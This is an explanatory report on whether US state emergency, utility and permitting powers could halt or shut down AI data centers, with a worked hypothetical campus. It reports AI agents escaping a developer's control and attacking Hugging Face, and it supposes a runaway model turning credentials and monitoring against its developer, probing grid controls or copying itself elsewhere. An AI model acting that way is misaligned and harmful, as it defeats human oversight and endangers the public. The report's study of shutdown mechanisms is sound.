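# US state emergency and utility powers as a means of halting AI data centers

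## Which state powers reach an AI data center?

American states hold much of the legal authority over the land, water, electricity and permits that a data center needs. In 2026 officials and researchers began to ask whether a state could use that authority to halt frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time and the work of training and running them. Halting can mean keeping new data centers from opening, as the governors of New York and Texas did for a time in the summer of 2026, or trying to switch off a data center that is already running. Officials have much less law to rely on when they try to switch one off.

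An AI data center is a group of warehouses full of specialized chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the largest sites through satellite images and permits, counts several buildings as one data center if they are close together (within about 10 kilometers, as a rule of thumb), share a hardware owner or operator, and run hardware made for AI. Developers use these sites to experiment on models, to train them (the long computation that produces a model), and to serve finished models to users. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest site in operation in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW). The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

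That figure covers only the computing hardware. Epoch estimates a whole site's peak demand, including cooling, by multiplying the hardware figure by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others, which would put New Carlisle near 1,240 MW. These are estimates of capacity, and a site may draw less on a given day. Epoch expects about four in five of its hardware figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The whole-site number matters more to a state official because a utility has to deliver that much power or the owner has to generate it.

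People want a fast way to stop an AI data center largely because of incidents with AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents took part over six days (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*).

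### The police power and who holds it

Almost anything a state does to a data center rests on its police power, the general authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of its people. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Police Power* (2006) describes this authority as inherent in state government and lists it among the powers that the Tenth Amendment reserves to the states. The federal government has no general police power and must rely on specific powers, such as the power to regulate interstate commerce. States may not use the police power in ways that violate the Bill of Rights or the Commerce Clause.

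State and federal rules often cover the same subjects. In most areas of health and safety, courts will enforce whichever rule is stricter, according to LSU Law Center's *The Police Power*. A state rule can therefore stand alongside federal regulation of the same subject, unless it conflicts with valid federal law or regulates a field reserved to the federal government. In either case, federal law overrides the state rule, which is called preemption.

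The legislature holds the state's police power and delegates parts of it by statute, so no single official has all of it. The legislature can ban or pause data centers outright, subject to the governor's veto. According to *Data Center Legislation*, a survey by the law firm McGuireWoods, Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April over an exemption for one project, and the legislature failed to override her veto.

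A governor directs the state's agencies and can also issue an emergency declaration, a formal finding under a state statute that gives the governor temporary extra powers. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* reports that many of these statutes cover any man-made event that threatens life or property, and that many let the governor suspend regulatory statutes, restrict movement and commandeer private property. It adds that legislators wrote many of them with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind. Cato, a libertarian think tank, wants these powers narrowed before anyone uses them on AI, but its description of their breadth is still useful.

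Electricity has its own set of authorities. The state utility commission, which some states call a public utility or public service commission, regulates retail service, and a data center that buys power from a utility is a retail customer. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) does not directly regulate retail sales or local distribution, and it does not approve the siting of power plants, as Resources for the Future's *FERC 101* explains. GAO, the audit office of Congress, also says that states have authority over the construction and siting of plants. This authority matters because many data centers now have their own power plants.

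How much a commission controls also depends on the state's electricity market. In much of the Southeast, the Northwest and the West, customers buy from the one utility that serves their area, while other states let them choose a supplier, according to the National Governors Association's *Electricity Markets*. Where customers can choose, one company may sell the power and another may own the wires, and an order to one does not bind the other.

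In many regions, a grid operator balances electricity supply and demand across the regional grid. When the grid runs short, the operator can order curtailment, a cut in the power a customer draws. Its job is to keep the grid stable, which does not require judging what a customer computes. The federal government supervises most grid operators. The main exception is ERCOT, which covers most of Texas, so the state has unusually direct control over its own grid.

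The state environmental agency issues air and water permits, including those for backup generators and gas turbines. Counties and cities decide on zoning and building, and NASEO, the association of state energy officials, notes that in many states they also handle siting and environmental impact. Their authority comes from the state, which can withdraw it. *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that a West Virginia law forbids counties and municipalities to limit the creation of data centers "in any way". Under an August 2026 order from Governor Josh Shapiro, by contrast, Pennsylvania issues no state permits for a data center until the project has every local approval. McGuireWoods, which advises developers, interprets this as a local veto.

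### Four stages in the life of a facility

Different ones of these bodies matter most at different stages of a project. The table shows the usual pattern, though the details vary by state.

| Stage | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | County or city; environmental agency; governor; legislature | Refuse zoning; withhold air and water permits; tell agencies to stop processing applications; enact a moratorium |
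| Grid connection | Utility; grid operator; utility commission; in some states the governor | Study the request, attach conditions, delay or refuse approval |
| Construction | County or city; environmental agency; courts | Inspect, stop work that breaches a permit, withhold permission to occupy |
| Operation | Environmental agency; utility and grid operator; utility commission; governor; courts | Enforce permit limits; curtail power in a shortage; change terms of service; declare an emergency; order the operator to stop |

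The state's position is strong at the first stage because the developer needs approval, and an agency can often stop the project by not responding. McGuireWoods counted more than 100 local governments that enacted bans or restrictions in 2026. The second stage, interconnection, covers the studies, approvals and physical work that connect a site to the grid. In some states an energy commission decides where a large customer may connect, which, as The Regulatory Review points out, lets it dictate where developers build.

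Halting a data center is harder once construction begins, because the developer holds permits and has spent money in reliance on them. Officials then generally need a breach by the developer or a new rule that applies to existing projects. Pennsylvania's order applied retroactively in one respect, by removing data centers already admitted to the state's fast-track permit program. Removal delays a builder but does not revoke a permit.

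By the fourth stage, the operator needs few further approvals. It still needs continuous power and valid generator permits, and it must obey court orders. To halt the data center at this point, officials must take something away from a working business, usually after notice and a hearing.

The early stages also pass quickly, with the largest sites going from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. One campus can also be at two stages at once. New Carlisle was running at about 1,037 MW in November 2026, while its owners planned to reach about 1,925 MW by 2028. An order against new capacity could stop such a campus from expanding but leave its existing capacity running.

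### A pause and a shutdown

A pause on new facilities is an order that stops approvals, permits or grid connections for data centers not yet operating. A shutdown of a running facility is an order that stops or reduces computing at a data center already in operation. Officials can carry out a pause by withholding approval, but a shutdown requires someone to open a breaker, stop a turbine or power down servers in time, possibly against the owner's wishes.

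An AI emergency would usually require a shutdown, because the model causing the harm is already running on working chips. An immediate pause on construction would affect only computing capacity that does not exist yet, some of it a year or more away, so it would not stop an agent that is breaking into hospitals this week. Someone who fears the next generation of models, and expects it to need larger sites than today's, could reasonably want to slow construction now as a policy that works over years.

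State officials also tend to come late to such an emergency. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, arrange the responses to an out-of-control system as a ladder with six rungs:

1. The developer, or the firm that deploys the model, detects the problem.
2. The developer or its cloud provider disconnects the system from networks and revokes its credentials.
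3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data center operator shuts down the facility.
5. Network companies cut the site's connections under compulsion.
6. The utility, the grid operator or the government cuts grid power.

Private firms can take the measures on the first four rungs by themselves. On this account, cutting grid power becomes relevant when the developer will not or cannot act, when the system has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or when people cannot agree quickly enough that control has been lost. A capable system might try to cause all three conditions at once.

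The white paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials could currently cut the power quickly and lawfully, and that the realistic way to compel a shutdown is through the courts. Grid rules do not provide for the urgent disconnection of an industrial site, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026), and a court order might come too late to stop an agent from copying itself elsewhere. No court has tested this reading in a real AI emergency, and Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that in a grave enough crisis a governor might act before settling the legal questions. They focus on a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, serious enough to stop but short of a civilizational emergency in which legal obstacles might be set aside.

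California's government appears to share the view that existing powers fall short. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The power would apply when a company refuses to contain its own system, and the legislature would first have to pass it, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The proposal targets models, and a data center is only one of the places where a model can run. Strong systems spread across many machines, so they can't be shut off at a single point, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

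### A hypothetical campus

This section tests each power in turn on an invented campus in an unnamed state. The campus needs 1,000 MW at full load, including cooling. By Epoch's ratios, about 710 to 830 MW of that is for the computing hardware. The upper end is close to the roughly 824 MW at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The local utility delivers 700 MW over the public grid, and gas turbines on the site supply the other 300 MW. The turbines are on-site generation, meaning power plants at or next to the data center that can supply it without the grid. This arrangement is realistic, since Anthropic is putting $3.4 billion into on-site gas turbines, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*.

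The whole campus is 60 days into a 100-day training run, although real sites often divide their chips among many jobs. The developer now tells the state that it has lost control of a model there. Colgan and colleagues use the research organization RAND's definition of loss of control, in which human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The developer has not stopped the campus, either because it cannot or because it will not. It has found no copy of the model elsewhere but cannot rule one out.

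The example favors the state in two ways. First, it involves a 1,000-megawatt training campus, whose location would be well known. The white paper deals with sites that serve models, which can be small, numerous and hard to find. Second, the example assumes that the state learns of the problem immediately. Under California's frontier AI law, a developer has 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A developer that took the full 15 days would report on day 75, after more than a third of the remaining run had passed. Newsom's panel wants to cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours.

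A pause on new facilities, signed on day 60, would leave all 1,000 MW running, and the training would finish on day 100. An order cutting the grid supply would remove 700 MW. The turbines that generate the other 300 MW could still power more than 200 MW of computing hardware, about twice the size at which Epoch starts to track an American site. Under the state's ordinary powers, the utility commission has authority over the grid service, and the environmental agency has authority over the turbines' permits.

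## Can state emergency powers shut down a running data center?

A governor who learned that a developer had lost control of an AI model would probably begin by declaring an emergency, which would be fairly easy in most states. Finding a power in the emergency statute that authorizes shutting down the computers would be harder, because most such powers let the state suspend its own rules or take things it needs for a rescue.

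The exact wording of emergency statutes matters because governors have few emergency powers of their own. Research cited in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (Schwab, 2026) finds that courts have almost always read little or no inherent authority into the constitutional clauses on executive power. Even strict courts accept implied powers that a governor needs to carry out an express one. From the 1970s, state legislatures passed emergency statutes that gave governors what Schwab calls a "toolbox", which includes suspending laws, moving public money and commandeering private property (taking it over for the state's use in an emergency).

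During the COVID-19 pandemic, all fifty governors declared emergencies over the same event for the first time. Schwab, a former general counsel of Pennsylvania, cites a count of 47 states that ordered non-essential businesses to close. Legislatures in fifteen states, including New York, Tennessee and Texas but not California, then passed laws to reduce governors' powers. Some set time limits as short as ten days, and some barred governors from closing businesses. Schwab thinks the legislatures went too far, so he is sympathetic to a broad reading of governors' powers.

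### Four state statutes

Texas and Tennessee have some of the country's largest AI sites, California has most of the leading American developers, and New York is one of the two states that paused new data centers in 2026. These four states' emergency statutes follow a common pattern but differ in what the governor may do after declaring an emergency.

| State | What counts as an emergency | Cyber events and energy shortages | What the governor may do | How long it lasts, and how the legislature can end it |
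|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Actual or imminent widespread or severe harm from any natural or man-made cause | Names both, but "energy emergency" covers only petroleum, natural gas and liquid fuel | Suspend procedural statutes and agency rules; commandeer private property; control access and occupancy; limit sales of combustibles | 30 days, renewable by the governor; the legislature may end it by law |
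| California | Disaster or extreme peril to people and property | Names cyberterrorism and "sudden and severe energy shortage" | Suspend procedural statutes and agency rules; commandeer private property; exercise the state's police power in the affected area | No fixed limit; the legislature may end it by concurrent resolution |
| New York | A disaster, actual or possibly imminent, that local governments cannot handle | Names a "cyber event" but no energy shortage | Suspend specific provisions of laws and rules; direct state agencies to help | Suspensions last 30 days and the governor may extend them; the legislature may end the emergency by concurrent resolution |
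| Tennessee | A natural, technological or man-made event that may cause substantial harm | Covers energy shortages, and technological events in general | Commandeer private property; control occupancy; limit or suspend utility services | A limited term, renewable by the governor; the legislature may end it by joint resolution |

All four definitions look broad enough to cover an AI system that threatens serious harm. Texas lists a "cybersecurity event" among its examples of a disaster (Texas Legislature, *Emergency Management*), and New York lists a "cyber event" alongside terrorism (New York State Senate). California's list includes cyberterrorism (Public.Law, *Government Code section 8558*). An attack by a model may not count as terrorism if nobody directed it, but California's list only gives examples, so the definition probably still covers such an attack. Virginia's emergency law also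 names cyber incidents, according to Greenberg (2022), *Examples of States that Expressly Include and Define Cyber Incidents*.

California has a separate category, the state of war emergency, which begins without a proclamation when an enemy of the United States attacks. A runaway model from an American company would be hard to fit into that category.

In 2020, New York's governor could "issue any directive" during certain listed disasters, according to Justia's *Suspension of Other Laws* (2020), and might have been able to order the campus's operator to stop. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Suspension of other laws*, no longer contains those words. It only lets the governor relax existing requirements by suspending specific provisions of laws and rules. Each suspension must depart from the normal rule as little as the response requires, according to FindLaw's *Suspension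 of other laws*.

### Energy emergencies

Three of the four states also provide for energy shortages. These provisions sound promising because they deal with supplying and rationing power.

Texas defines an energy emergency as a temporary shortage of petroleum, natural gas or liquid fuel that makes it necessary to reduce demand or allocate supply. The definition does not include electricity. California defines it as a rapid, unforeseen shortage of energy, caused for example by an embargo, sabotage or a natural disaster, according to a 2010 copy of the code on Justia. Tennessee's wording is the broadest. An order by Governor Bill Lee describes an energy emergency as one that arises from a present or threatened shortage of usable energy resources.

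All three require a shortage, and the example campus has plenty of power. A governor could argue that a 1,000-megawatt customer strains everyone else's supply, which might be true during a heat wave or a winter storm. The state could then justify cutting the campus's power, but only until the shortage ended, even if the model was still out of control. A judge might also scrutinize a finding of shortage that the governor had made for some other reason.

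California leaves energy shortages to utility regulators first. Local officials can proclaim a local emergency over a shortage only if it requires extraordinary measures beyond the authority of the Public Utilities Commission, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*.

Governors have also used energy emergencies to get more energy to people, which is very different from cutting off a paying customer. Lee's order responded to a disruption in heating fuel and damage to power lines, and eased rules so fuel and utility crews could move more freely.

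### The campus on day 60

To act against the campus, the governor needs a finding, an order, and a way to deliver it to the right people and enforce it.

Finding that a disaster exists or is imminent is the easiest part. Losing control of a model is not damage in itself, but Texas also allows a declaration when there is an imminent threat of widespread or severe damage. The developer's admission that it had lost control would be strong evidence of such a threat. According to Justia's *State Declaration of Disaster Emergency* (2022), New York requires that local governments be unable to respond adequately, and few counties would claim to know how to contain a frontier model. A Texas declaration has to describe the disaster, the conditions that caused it and the area under threat. The governor's staff would file it with the state's emergency management division, the secretary of state and the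 county clerk. All of this could happen on the same day.

The declaration alone would not shut down the campus. The governor would then have to choose a power, and the most common one, suspending rules, would do little here because it removes duties from officials and companies without creating new ones. In Texas, for example, the governor could suspend agency rules that delay action against the turbines' permits. The governor might also suspend a rule that requires a utility to give notice before disconnecting a customer. The utility could then cut off the 700 MW it delivers, but it would not have to.

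Clearing the site would not stop the computing either. The Texas governor may control who enters a disaster area and who occupies buildings there. A mayor or county judge (the head of county government in Texas) who orders an evacuation may authorize reasonable force to remove people who stay. But a training run can continue for some time with nobody in the building, and developers can manage it from elsewhere. The evacuation would also remove the people who know how to shut down the campus safely.

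One section of the Texas statute lets the governor order the state's Department of Information Resources to disconnect a network from the internet if a substantial external threat endangers it. The power covers only networks that state agencies use, or that belong to other bodies receiving security services from the department, so it does not cover a private campus. The example also doesn't meet the external-threat requirement, because the danger comes from inside the network.

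The governors of Texas and Tennessee may limit the sale and transportation of combustibles. Natural gas is combustible, so a lawyer might argue that this power covers fuel for the turbines that supply the other 300 MW. Both statutes list combustibles with alcohol and explosives, which suggests that legislators were thinking about riots. A judge could easily reject the argument on that ground.

Tennessee's statute comes closest to authorizing a power cut. Justia's *2010 Tennessee Code* (2010) includes the authority to limit or suspend gas and water mains, electric power distribution "and all other utility services". On the example campus, this would cover the grid supply, the gas for the turbines and any cooling water from the public main. None of the other three statutes gives the governor such a direct way to stop both sources of electricity.

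There are still several reasons for caution about the Tennessee power. The same sentence mentions lighting devices and describes the governor as acting in the general public interest, so it reads more like a plan for blackouts or broken pipes across an area than a way to act against one customer. The statute, as Tennessee's attorney general quoted it in 2006, also requires the governor to proceed "through proper process of law". That text predates the pandemic, and Tennessee later restricted its governor's emergency powers. Much of the state's electricity also comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that the governor does not command.

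In Texas, commandeering is probably the best way to shut down a running data center. The governor may "commandeer or use any private property" after finding it necessary to cope with a disaster. The state could take possession of the main switchgear and the turbine controls and have its own people turn everything off. The operator would only have to let them in. Owners would certainly invoke the statute's compensation rules, which refer to property whose "use or destruction" the governor ordered. The rules also cover firebreaks, the strips that crews clear to keep a fire from spreading. Legislators evidently expected that the state would sometimes have to ruin private property to contain a disaster, which makes switching off a data center seem a less unusual use of the power.

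California's governor has a broader power. Section 8627 of the state's Government Code allows the governor to exercise all of the state's police power in the area of the emergency and issue the orders needed to carry out the emergency act. This may well be enough to support an order to a named company. But the section does not mention computing or electricity, which may be one reason Newsom's panel wants an explicit shutdown power.

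New York's governor has the weakest claim of the four to close the campus, but local officials there might, on paper, have a better one. Section 24 of the state's Executive Law lets a county executive or mayor declare a local emergency and designate zones in which they can prohibit the occupancy and use of buildings. These orders expire after a few days unless the official renews them.

None of the four states clearly gives its governor the power to order one company to stop computing. The available powers involve cutting off the company's electricity, taking its property or closing its building, or they depend on a very general grant of authority.

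If the governor signs an order anyway, someone has to deliver it to a person who can carry it out. The land, the chips, the turbines and the model may belong to different companies. An order addressed only to the developer might achieve nothing, because the developer has already lost control, and one addressed only to the utility would leave the turbines running. Texas's filing rules help the public learn of a disaster, but they don't provide a procedure for serving an order on a company. The governor's lawyers would have to identify the utility, the site operator and whoever runs the turbines, and tell each of them what to do and by when.

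The penalties for refusing are small. A Texas emergency plan can make it an offense to disobey an order issued under it, but the fine cannot exceed $1,000. At an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, $1,000 would buy a little over a minute of the campus's electricity. The plan can also set a jail term of up to 180 days, which might worry a site manager more.

The state can also use force. Tennessee's governor may call out the National Guard if people violently resist the law, or in another grave emergency, according to TCA Reader's *Title 58 Military Affairs, Emergencies and Civil Defense*. Soldiers could control the entrance, but opening high-voltage equipment safely requires engineers, and those who know the site work for the operator or the utility. The governor would need their cooperation or a trained replacement crew.

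The operator could meanwhile ask a judge to block the order. Texas bars temporary stays only when the governor changes land-use or building standards to protect public safety. That bar does not cover an order to shut down a running facility, so a court could suspend the order while the case continued.

A Texas declaration expires after 30 days unless the governor renews it. If the governor signed one on day 60 of a training run and the state shut down the campus that day, the developer could restart from its last saved copy of the model on day 90 and finish the remaining 40 days of training on about day 130. The governor could instead keep renewing the declaration. The legislature could end it only by passing a law, which the governor could veto.

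### The case for and against the power

The best argument that governors have this power is that they did something similar in 2020, when they relied on public health statutes and emergency declarations to order huge numbers of private businesses to stop operating. An order against a single campus whose developer admits to losing control of its AI would be narrower than one closing every restaurant in the state. The danger would also be easier to trace to the business being closed.

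The power to commandeer supports this argument. If the governor may take over the campus and switch it off, then ordering the operator to switch it off is a milder way to reach the same result. A court that accepts implied powers could treat the order as part of the power to take the property.

Texas legislators also seem to have assumed that their statute reaches private businesses. In 2021 they amended it to specify that it does not authorize anyone to restrict gun makers, gun shops or shooting ranges in connection with a disaster. They would have had little reason to do this if the governor could not otherwise restrict businesses, though they may only have wanted to remove doubt.

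The best argument that states lack this power is that legislators listed specific emergency powers, and ordering a data center to stop computing is not among them. Texas lawmakers considered emergency disconnection of computers and allowed it only for networks that the state serves. Tennessee lawmakers spelled out the state's power over electricity and gas, which suggests that they did not think the law's general wording was enough. New York's law once included a broad power to issue directives but no longer does.

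The general provisions in Texas also give the governor less power than they seem to. Executive orders have the force of law, but the governor issues them "under this chapter", so another section arguably has to supply the power. The statute recognizes that everyone has a duty to manage their property so that it does not unreasonably interfere with emergency work, including by accepting restrictions on its use, but the chapter does not increase or decrease that duty. Relying on broad wording is also risky. During the pandemic, a Michigan court cut back the governor's emergency powers at the legislature's request, as Schwab notes.

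The argument against a state's power to shut down a data center seems stronger in Texas and New York if the governor only orders the company to stop. It is weaker if a Texas governor commandeers the switchgear, because the statute allows the taking of "any" private property and is written on the expectation that some of it will be destroyed. Tennessee's utility power has a good basis in the statute's text, but its scope is uncertain, and courts could read California's general grant either to allow a shutdown or not. A governor would probably have a better chance in court by taking over the equipment than by ordering the operator to turn it off.

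The first judge to hear the case might not want to let a system restart when its own developer calls it out of control, whatever the statute allows. This could give the state a few days or weeks. Relying on that would be risky, because the judge could just as easily decide that the governor had no authority and that the developer should handle its own model.

### Continuity-of-government clauses

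Thirty-five state constitutions also contain continuity-of-government clauses, which give emergency powers to the legislature. *State Constitutions and Legislative Continuity in a 9/11 World* (Daleo, 2009) reports that the federal government proposed a model text in 1957 and that the states adopted their versions between 1959 and 1966, fourteen of them on a single day in November 1960. The states were preparing for a nuclear attack that might kill or scatter much of a state's government.

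The clauses generally let the legislature provide for people to take over public offices when the usual holders are unavailable, and adopt other measures that are "necessary and proper" to keep the government operating. They take effect only when the legislature passes statutes under them. Daleo found that eleven states had used them to waive the normal quorum (the minimum number of members who must be present) after an attack. Eleven had arranged for unelected substitutes to replace missing legislators.

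*In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (2024), by law professor Kevin Frazier, applies these clauses to AI. Frazier argues that states are more likely to face serious disorder as AI develops and spreads. He also thinks scholars have paid too much attention to governors, since many of them lost authority during the pandemic while legislatures gained it. Courts have rarely had to interpret the clauses, and he wants scholars to work out what they mean before a crisis. He interprets them using the New Haven School, an approach to law that draws on many disciplines and openly considers policy.

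The usefulness of a continuity-of-government clause depends largely on which emergencies trigger it. Ohio's *Continuity of government operations in emergencies caused by enemy attack* (State of Ohio, 1961) applies only to disasters caused by an enemy attack. New York's *Continuity of state and local governmental operations in periods of emergency* (New York State Senate) also covers disasters "natural or otherwise".

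The history favors a narrow reading of "enemy attack". In *States need to define emergency*, Frazier writes that the voters who ratified these clauses had nuclear war in mind and probably thought of an enemy as another country. He thinks the text leaves open whether a cyberattack on critical infrastructure is close enough to a nuclear attack to qualify, and whether a major terrorist organization could count as an enemy.

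The example campus is an even harder case because an American company built the model, no foreign government is using it, and it has not yet attacked anything. Ohio's legislature would have to argue that software can be an enemy and that losing control of it amounts to an attack. New York would avoid that problem because its clause also covers other disasters.

But even in New York, the legislature's measures must serve the continuity of government, and in the example legislators can still meet, agencies can still issue orders and courts are still open. If the model had disabled the state's payment systems and emergency call centers, the clause would fit much better. A dangerous training run on a private campus mainly threatens the public, at least until it interferes with the government's ability to function.

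A court might leave these questions to the legislature. Frazier reports that judges have generally deferred to legislatures in the few cases where legislatures used the clauses, and that in most states the legislature probably decides whether an emergency exists. A few states give that decision to the governor alone. A legislature that called an AI event an enemy attack might therefore succeed, even if the clause's drafters would not have expected that use.

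The legislature in the example would gain little by using these clauses. Frazier thinks they could give legislatures substantial and even extra-constitutional powers, but some states limit them. Florida's legislature may depart from the state constitution only as far as the emergency requires, according to 50 Constitutions' *Enemy Attack*. Washington lists the rules that its legislature may set aside, and those visible in the Washington State Legislature's *Article 2, Section 42* concern the seat of government, membership, the quorum and the passage of bills. These exceptions would help a disrupted legislature pass a law, but one that can still meet already holds the police power. With 40 days of training left, it might have time to pass an ordinary statute against the campus.

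Frazier advises states to define "emergency" and "enemy" now or remove the clauses. He worries that legislators would otherwise stretch the terms to suit their politics, or refuse to invoke the clauses in a disaster that called for them.

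## Can a utility commission refuse, limit or cut off a data center's power?

A state utility commission can make a data center wait for service, pay heavily for it and accept power cuts when the grid runs short. It has much less authority to refuse or disconnect a paying customer because of what the customer's computers do. Commissions regulate electric service, and a data center's electricity use looks much the same whether or not a training run has escaped its developer's control.

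Many of the rules for large loads, which are customers whose demand exceeds a set threshold (75 MW in Texas law), date from 2025 and 2026. In 2025, ERCOT expected demand on its grid, which peaked at 86 gigawatts (GW) in 2024, to grow by 130 to 150 GW by 2030, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). The Texas legislature responded with Senate Bill 6, which changed how large loads connect to the grid and what they must do in a shortage.

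### From application to operation

A developer first asks the local utility for a connection of a certain size. In Texas, the developer must show that it controls the land, disclose information about the project and pay for an initial study. A March 2026 draft of the state's rules set the fee at $100,000 for projects of up to 250 MW and $300,000 for larger ones, plus any study costs above those amounts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*. The commission's power at this step is to decide what a complete application must include, because incomplete applications do not proceed.

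The utility and the grid operator then study whether the existing lines can carry the load and what they would need to build. These studies can delay a project for a long time, and the commission approves the rules for them. In June 2026 the Texas commission let ERCOT study projects of 75 MW or more in batches. Utility Dive reported that officials said the old project-by-project reviews had become "lengthy and repetitive".

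About 205 GW of requests were eligible for the first batch, which ERCOT calls Batch Zero, according to the trade magazine POWER (2026). ERCOT planned to start the study by September 2, 2026, and publish results on April 9, 2027. It would then decide by June 8 how many megawatts each project could draw in each year from 2028 to 2032, so a developer might get less power than it asked for, or get it later. But after Governor Abbott ordered an audit of data centers in August, ERCOT announced that it would miss its first deadline for classifying projects, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq (2026).

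Developers also had to post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt in July 2026 to stay in Batch Zero. For the example campus's 700 MW of grid power, this would be $35 million. A deposit that size discourages developers who have land and a business plan but no customers. It would do little to deter a leading AI company, since Anthropic is spending almost a hundred times as much on gas turbines.

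After the study, the developer signs a service agreement with the utility. The Texas draft gave the developer 30 days to sign or lose its place. Many of the agreement's terms come from the tariff, the approved document that sets a utility's rates and terms of service for a class of customers. Through the tariff, a commission can require long contracts, minimum monthly payments and a contribution to the cost of new lines. It can also approve interruptible service, in which a customer accepts occasional cuts in return for a lower price or an earlier connection. Because the customer agreed to the cuts in advance, it has little basis for objecting when the utility cuts its supply for one of the agreed reasons, which normally concern the state of the grid.

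Next, the utility builds the connection and switches it on, provided the data center meets certain technical standards. Meeting them can cost far more than the deposit. The Texas commission has approved ERCOT rules on "ride-through", the ability of equipment to stay connected during a brief electrical disturbance. An industry representative quoted in E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* expected her members to pay $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt to comply. At that price, the work for the campus's grid supply would cost $350 million to $700 million. The industry has an interest in a high estimate, but even a fraction of that cost could delay a project.

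Once the data center is running, its power can be cut through curtailment or disconnection. Curtailment usually lasts only until the grid recovers. Disconnection ends service to a particular customer. A utility's service rules typically allow it for unpaid bills, tampering, a serious breach of the service terms or a dangerous condition on the customer's premises. Unless there is a hazard, the customer usually gets notice and time to fix the problem.

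### The duty to serve

A utility with an exclusive territory generally must supply anyone in the area who requests service, pays for it and accepts the approved terms. This duty to serve comes in exchange for the monopoly, because customers the utility turned away would have nobody else to buy from.

A related rule bans undue discrimination, which means a utility may not favor or punish one of two customers in essentially the same position. It may still charge a steel mill and a bakery different rates, because they use the grid differently and cost different amounts to supply. State statutes contain both rules, though the wording varies.

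Suppose a utility supplies two 700-megawatt data centers, one training the runaway model and the other streaming films. They need similar substations and pay similar bills. To serve only the second, the utility would have to make a judgment about AI that its tariff does not require and its staff are not trained to make. There is also good reason not to give utilities a general right to judge what their customers do, because the ban on discrimination protects newspapers, clinics and casinos from a utility manager who disapproves of them.

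A utility commission's authority comes from statutes about rates, service and reliability. If it ordered a disconnection over a model's behavior, the data center's owner would argue that it was regulating AI under an electricity law. In Texas, data centers and other large industrial users already make a narrower argument of this kind, according to E&E News. They say that ERCOT has no authority over retail customers of any size, and that the Texas commission should not have approved the ride-through rules. Those rules concern electrical equipment, and an order about a training run would be much further from the commission's normal work.

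But the ban covers only *undue* discrimination, and officials already distinguish between customers partly by how they use power. Hospitals get priority in a shortage, and Senate Bill 6 exempts some industrial plants and natural gas facilities from its cuts. FERC commissioner David Rosner argues that data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers in an emergency, and that state regulators should write the rules (FOX 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*). He would cut their power only when reliability requires it and after customers who volunteer to reduce their use have done so.

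A commission could try to extend this reasoning to the campus. A model with the skills of the agents that attacked Hugging Face might break into a utility's systems. If engineers caught the campus's model probing the local grid's controls, the commission could defend a disconnection as protecting other customers' service, and reliability would be a real reason for the order.

Without evidence like that, the commission would have to rely on a general duty to protect the public interest, which is a weaker basis. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that the words "public interest" in the federal power and gas statutes took their meaning from the purposes of those statutes and did not let the federal regulator promote the general welfare. State courts can read their own utility laws differently, but many would probably also interpret the words by the law's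 purpose, which is to provide reliable power at fair prices.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas Senate Bill 6 took effect on June 20, 2025. Its connection standards apply when a new or expanded connection would bring a site's total load above 75 MW. The state's utility commission can lower that threshold if it finds this necessary, but cannot raise it. Because the law counts the whole site's load, a developer can't avoid the standards by adding 50 MW at a time to a large campus.

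The developer must disclose whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. The rule does not cover duplicate requests in other states. The developer may leave out competitively sensitive details, and the utility may share the information only with the commission and ERCOT. Duplicate requests make future demand look bigger than it is. By July 2026, ERCOT's queue had reached 474 GW, more than five times its record demand. Data centers accounted for about 90% of the queue, according to POWER.

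The developer must also tell the utility about any on-site backup generators that could meet at least half of the site's demand, and the utility passes this on to ERCOT. In an energy emergency, once ERCOT has used almost all the reserves it can buy on the market, it can tell the utility to have these customers either start their generators or reduce their load. A data center with enough generators could obey the order and keep every chip running. The order would then reduce demand on the grid, which is all the grid operator needs, but it would not stop a model.

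None of these disclosures covers the models that a data center trains or runs. The separate audit that Abbott ordered has more than 250 questions, but KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) says they aim to find out about effects on nearby communities, tax breaks and the resources that sites need. ERCOT planned to present the results to the commission on December 17, 2026.

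The law's strongest provision covers firm load shed, the forced outages that a grid operator orders as a last resort to prevent a wider collapse. Every utility that serves customers at transmission voltage (directly from the high-voltage network) must have a procedure for cutting their load during these outages. It must install any necessary equipment before connecting them and, where feasible, confer with them to coordinate the cuts.

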